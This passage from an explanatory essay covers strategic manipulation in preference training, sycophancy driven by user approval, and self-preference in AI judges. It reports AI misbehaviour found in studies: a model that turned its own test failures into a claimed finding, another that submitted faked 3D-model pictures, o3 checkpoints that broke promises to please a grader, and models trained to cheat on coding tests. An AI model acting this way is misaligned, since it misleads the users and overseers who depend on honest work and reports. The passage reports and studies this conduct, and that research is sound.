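Existing methods fail this test even with two raters. In one of the paper's examples, the raters care about different features, which we can call detail for the first rater and warmth for the second. Answer A has 0.5 of each, while B has 0.75 of detail and no warmth. The developer should choose A, because its total value is 1 and B's is 0.75. But if the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, A's reported total drops to 0.5. The developer then chooses B, and the first rater gets 0.75 instead of 0.5. The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method meant to protect whichever rater is worst off.

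A single strategic rater can do far more damage when the answers differ in a feature nobody cares about. In a version with round numbers, answer A is worth 1 to each of ten raters and nothing to an eleventh. Answer B is worth 0.01 to the eleventh and nothing to the rest, but it also contains 1.01 units of the irrelevant feature, such as a particular phrase. If the method accepts weights of up to 10, the eleventh rater can claim a weight of 10 on that phrase. B's reported total is 10.1, just above A's 10, so the developer chooses B and the true total falls from 10 to 0.01.

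This worst case depends on the ten honest raters using only a tenth of the strength the method allows. If they held their views as strongly as the eleventh pretends to, the lie wouldn't be enough to outweigh them. A tighter limit on weights would reduce the damage, but it would also ignore people who really do care more.

Making manipulation impossible also has a price. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, concerns voting rules that can elect any of three or more candidates. If no voter can ever gain by lying under such a rule, it must be a dictatorship, which always elects one particular voter's favourite. Kleine Buening and colleagues apply this to preference training as follows:

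1. Take any election and turn each candidate into an answer with a feature that no other answer has.
2. Give each rater a weight of 1 on their favourite, just under 1 on their second choice and almost 0 on the rest.
3. Run the strategyproof training method, and elect the candidate whose answer it produces.

This procedure is a voting rule that no rater can manipulate, so it must either follow one rater or choose between two fixed answers. If it involves chance, it is a random mixture of such rules. Both kinds of rule do badly in some cases. With five raters, a rule that follows one of them may choose an answer worth 1 to that rater and almost nothing to the other four, even though another answer is worth 0.99 to that rater and 1 to each of the others. The chosen answer has a total value of about 1, compared with 4.99 for the alternative. A rule that chooses between two fixed answers does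 badly whenever all the raters dislike both.

In the worst case, a strategyproof method can do k times worse than the best policy, and more data doesn't help. But if raters mostly agree, following one of them does almost as well as the best policy.

### A median for preference training

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the bound by adding an assumption and accepting a method that is only approximately strategyproof. The method fits a separate Bradley–Terry model to each rater's choices and builds a region of plausible weights around each estimate. For every combination of values in those regions, it takes the median of each weight across raters. It then picks the policy with the best worst-case result over all these medians.

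The added assumption is that the policy can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. The best policy then sets a feature to its maximum if its median weight is positive and to its minimum if that median is negative. A rater who wants more detail gains nothing by exaggerating, since only the sign of the median matters. The assumption rules out the earlier choice between detail and warmth, where more of one meant less of the other. Real chatbots face many such trade-offs, such as the one between a complete answer and a short one.

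If the method knew every rater's weights exactly, honesty would always be a best strategy. In practice it has to estimate them, and estimation errors can flip a sign. With high probability, the most a rater can gain by lying is proportional to

κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and κ is larger if the rater's comparisons leave some possible policies poorly tested. Raters can't influence κ, because the developer chooses the comparisons. Four times as many comparisons per rater roughly halve the possible gain.

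With k raters making n comparisons each, the loss in average liking has two parts, one proportional to √(d/k) and the other to k√(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors and coverage. Adding raters shrinks the first part but enlarges the second. Going from 10 raters to 100 divides the first part by about 3. To keep the second from growing, each rater would have to make 100 times as many comparisons, so the total would rise 1,000-fold.

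The first part also relies on the median approaching the mean as the number of raters grows, which may not happen if opinions are lopsided. If 60% of raters put a weight of −1 on a feature and 40% put +4, the mean is +1 and the median is −1. The method turns the feature down even though raters would benefit on average from turning it up, and adding more raters in the same proportions doesn't fix this. The published theorem doesn't include this condition, so its guarantee of approaching the best policy looks too strong for groups that include a minority with strong preferences.

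### Charging raters or changing their weights

Other researchers propose charging raters for influence. Several schemes that Kleine Buening and colleagues cite extend the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule from auctions, under which each participant pays for the harm their report causes to everyone else. If four raters together value answer A at $6, and a fifth values answer B at $4, A should win. The fifth could make B win by claiming it is worth $7, but would then pay $6 for something they value at $4.

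Two colluding raters can defeat the rule. If each claims that B is worth $10, B would win even without one of them, so neither changes the result alone and neither pays. The scheme also requires people to pay to take part, whereas developers normally pay raters. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. One of the papers they cite applies the idea to online advertising, where participants are used to paying for influence.

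The same paper describes a method by Hao and Duan that instead changes the raters' weights over time. Raters give feedback one after another, and the method gradually identifies the most accurate rater and gives them more weight. In a simple rule of this kind, five raters start with equal weight, and each mistake reduces a rater's current weight by a fifth. If one rater makes six mistakes and the others make one each, that rater's share of the total weight falls from 20% to under 8%.

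This works if there is some way to learn which raters were right. If the method judges accuracy by agreement with the group, it fails when raters share a stake, for the same reason that Dawid and Skene's method does. A rater can also gain weight by answering honestly on other topics, then use that weight to influence the one they care about. Kleine Buening and colleagues add that Hao and Duan assume raters want to move the estimated scores, whereas real raters probably care about what the chatbot does.

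The evidence for all these schemes is mostly mathematical. Kleine Buening and colleagues offer proofs but no experiments on a language model. The truth-serum experiments did use language models, but they rewarded answers to factual questions, which is a different problem from handling raters who disagree about how a chatbot should behave.

A developer could test a scheme by replacing one real rater's choices with simulated lies, retraining, and measuring how far the chatbot moves towards that rater's aim. An and Du describe a problem with similar tests in auction design, where researchers train neural networks to set the rules and search for lies that would benefit a bidder. A weak search misses some of these lies, so rules that look safe during training can fail against a better search. A developer who finds no lie that helps the rater therefore has only limited evidence that the scheme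 is safe.

### Users' approval ratings

Many chatbots let users rate an answer with a thumb up or down. These users are not hired raters, and they often have a stake in the answer. An author who asks whether a novel is ready for publishers hopes to hear "yes", and a person who describes a quarrel with a neighbour hopes to hear that the neighbour was wrong. Their approval is therefore a loose proxy for whether the answer was right or useful.

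The stake can be estimated by showing the same conversations to people who have nothing riding on them. If 80% of the novelists approve of praise and 50% approve of accurate criticism, while outsiders approve of the two 45% and 65% of the time, the effect of the stake is

(80 − 50) − (45 − 65) = 50 points

Outsiders know less about what the user needed, so some of that difference may be legitimate. Asking the novelists again after the publishers have replied would be a better test, but few of them will answer.

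Missing ratings can also make the approval rate misleading. If 2% of 700 satisfied users click thumbs up and 10% of 300 dissatisfied users click thumbs down, there are 14 thumbs up and 30 thumbs down. The approval rate is then 32%, although 70% of users were satisfied. Comparing two versions of a chatbot by approval rate works only if users' clicking habits are the same for both.

Training on approval can encourage sycophancy, but developers can measure sycophancy separately and train against it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent training methods against ten alignment failures, including sycophancy. Across the ten failures, the best methods substantially reduced the targeted failure, including on a test the agents hadn't trained for. They also did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers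 who had up to eight hours each. This is encouraging for flattery that the public tests cover, but a developer who keeps adding new approval ratings will keep adding a cause of sycophancy.

### AI models as judges

AI models now do much of the rating. Their errors can depend on whose work they are judging, even though they earn no money from their choices. The provenance record should therefore list each model as an author, with its name and version.

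Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on the work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe a pilot experiment from an earlier round of tests, in which GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A model that misses such a flaw while writing a report may well miss it while grading one.

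AI judges often favour their own output. This isn't always a bias, because the output may be better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out. People sometimes prefer AI output too. In *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026), former journal editors preferred AI-written reviews of research papers to those of well-paid experts in a large majority of cases, as did an AI judge.

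To separate bias from quality, one can hold the answer fixed and vary the judge:

bias = average rank from outside judges − rank from the model that wrote the answer

If an answer's average rank is 3.4 from the outsiders and 2.6 from its author, the bias is 0.8 places. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) used a similar measure on medical answers and found that models still ranked their own answers more favourably than the panel did. One model, Qwen, ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, even though fewer than 1% of judgements put them first.

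Hiding the names didn't remove the effect, and revealing them slightly reduced it. The models also favoured answers from other models in their family about as much as their own. This suggests that they respond more to a familiar style than to knowing who wrote the answer, so deleting names from the file is not enough to remove the effect. The measure assumes that the panel is a fair standard, so it would not detect a bias toward a style that all the judges like.

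The size of the bias varies between studies. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two judges chose the output of smaller models from their own families 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points more often than other judges did. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found that judges favoured their own family only slightly, though the character developers had trained into a judge changed its scores on identical stories. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues in which more capable models did not show less self-preference and sometimes showed more.

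Even a small bias can matter if developers train on the judge's choices. A 3.8-point bias turns an even split into 53.8% to 46.2%. With β at 0.1, as in the earlier example, the trained chatbot would then give the favoured answer 82% of the time.

The story researchers used a majority vote of several judges to reduce the problem. That makes sense here because judges from different families favour different authors, so their biases partly cancel. A vote won't remove a bias that all the judges share, such as the preference for long answers that researchers have found in AI judges.

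AI judges can also be wrong because judging is hard. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test by the Center for AI Safety on real freelance projects. Automated graders calibrated on older models gave two newer models success rates about 2.5 to 3 times those given by human reviewers, although they ranked the models in roughly the right order. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of a 3D model, and a reviewer had to open the 3D model to notice. A developer who sees inflated scores should check how the judge scores other models' work before blaming self-preference.

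### What a model learns from its grader

A model that earns high scores from a grader with a stake in the outcome may have learned the particular behaviour the grader rewarded, or it may have learned to work out what the grader wants and supply it. The two look identical as long as the grader stays the same.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Changing that belief alone wasn't enough, because a model that learns that graders like a certain coding style may reasonably assume that users like it too. The researchers therefore set the grader against somebody else. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers one style and users prefer the opposite, and a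 second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Then they measured

gap = rate of the style when the grader wants it − rate when users want it

A positive gap means that the model's answers favour the grader's preference. The researchers used roughly 9,200 invented documents, such as memos and news articles, for each pair of preferences. None of the documents showed an AI model following either preference, so the model couldn't copy the behaviour from them. The researchers avoided stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognise a test and adjust its behaviour.

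Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, the user or the developer's leadership. It identified the right party in most tests. The exception was the user-pleasing model, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. They attribute this to weak training of that model, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader. Even so, the result leaves some doubt about the method's findings when the gaps between parties are small.

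They then applied the method to four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, models from the later stages sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the gap changed much less, so the models hadn't just become more responsive to documents in general. The shift toward the grader was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed in the other two.

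Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the task only by breaking the promise. In one condition, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted the task finished.

| Stage of training | Broken promises when the grader rewards finishing | Broken promises when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
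|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model broke promises 87% of the time, close to its rate before it had seen any of the documents, so the documents didn't teach it to break them. It stopped when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

Models that had learned to cheat on coding tests provided further evidence. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two of them. On short programming tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points for one of these two models and 33 points for the same model without that training. For the other, the gap was 15 points with the training and 2 without it.

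The o3 results come from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and from versions without safety training, so they don't show how the released o3 behaves. Training on the documents may have had side effects. The researchers had to adjust their method many times before it worked reliably, so a gap of zero in a new model could mean that training on the documents hadn't worked. If some documents were more convincing than others, that could bias the gap at any one stage, but it can't easily explain why the gap grew, because the researchers used the same documents at every stage.

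The grader in these experiments was a program, so they don't show that a model learns to serve a human rater's private interest. But a model trained on the hospital staff's choices might leave errors out of its summaries when it expects the staff to grade it, and include them when it expects an inspector. It would then pass an inspector's test and go on producing vague summaries on the ward. To check for this, a developer could adapt the method by training two copies of the model on documents that give the staff and the inspector opposite preferences, then counting how many known errors each copy leaves out.
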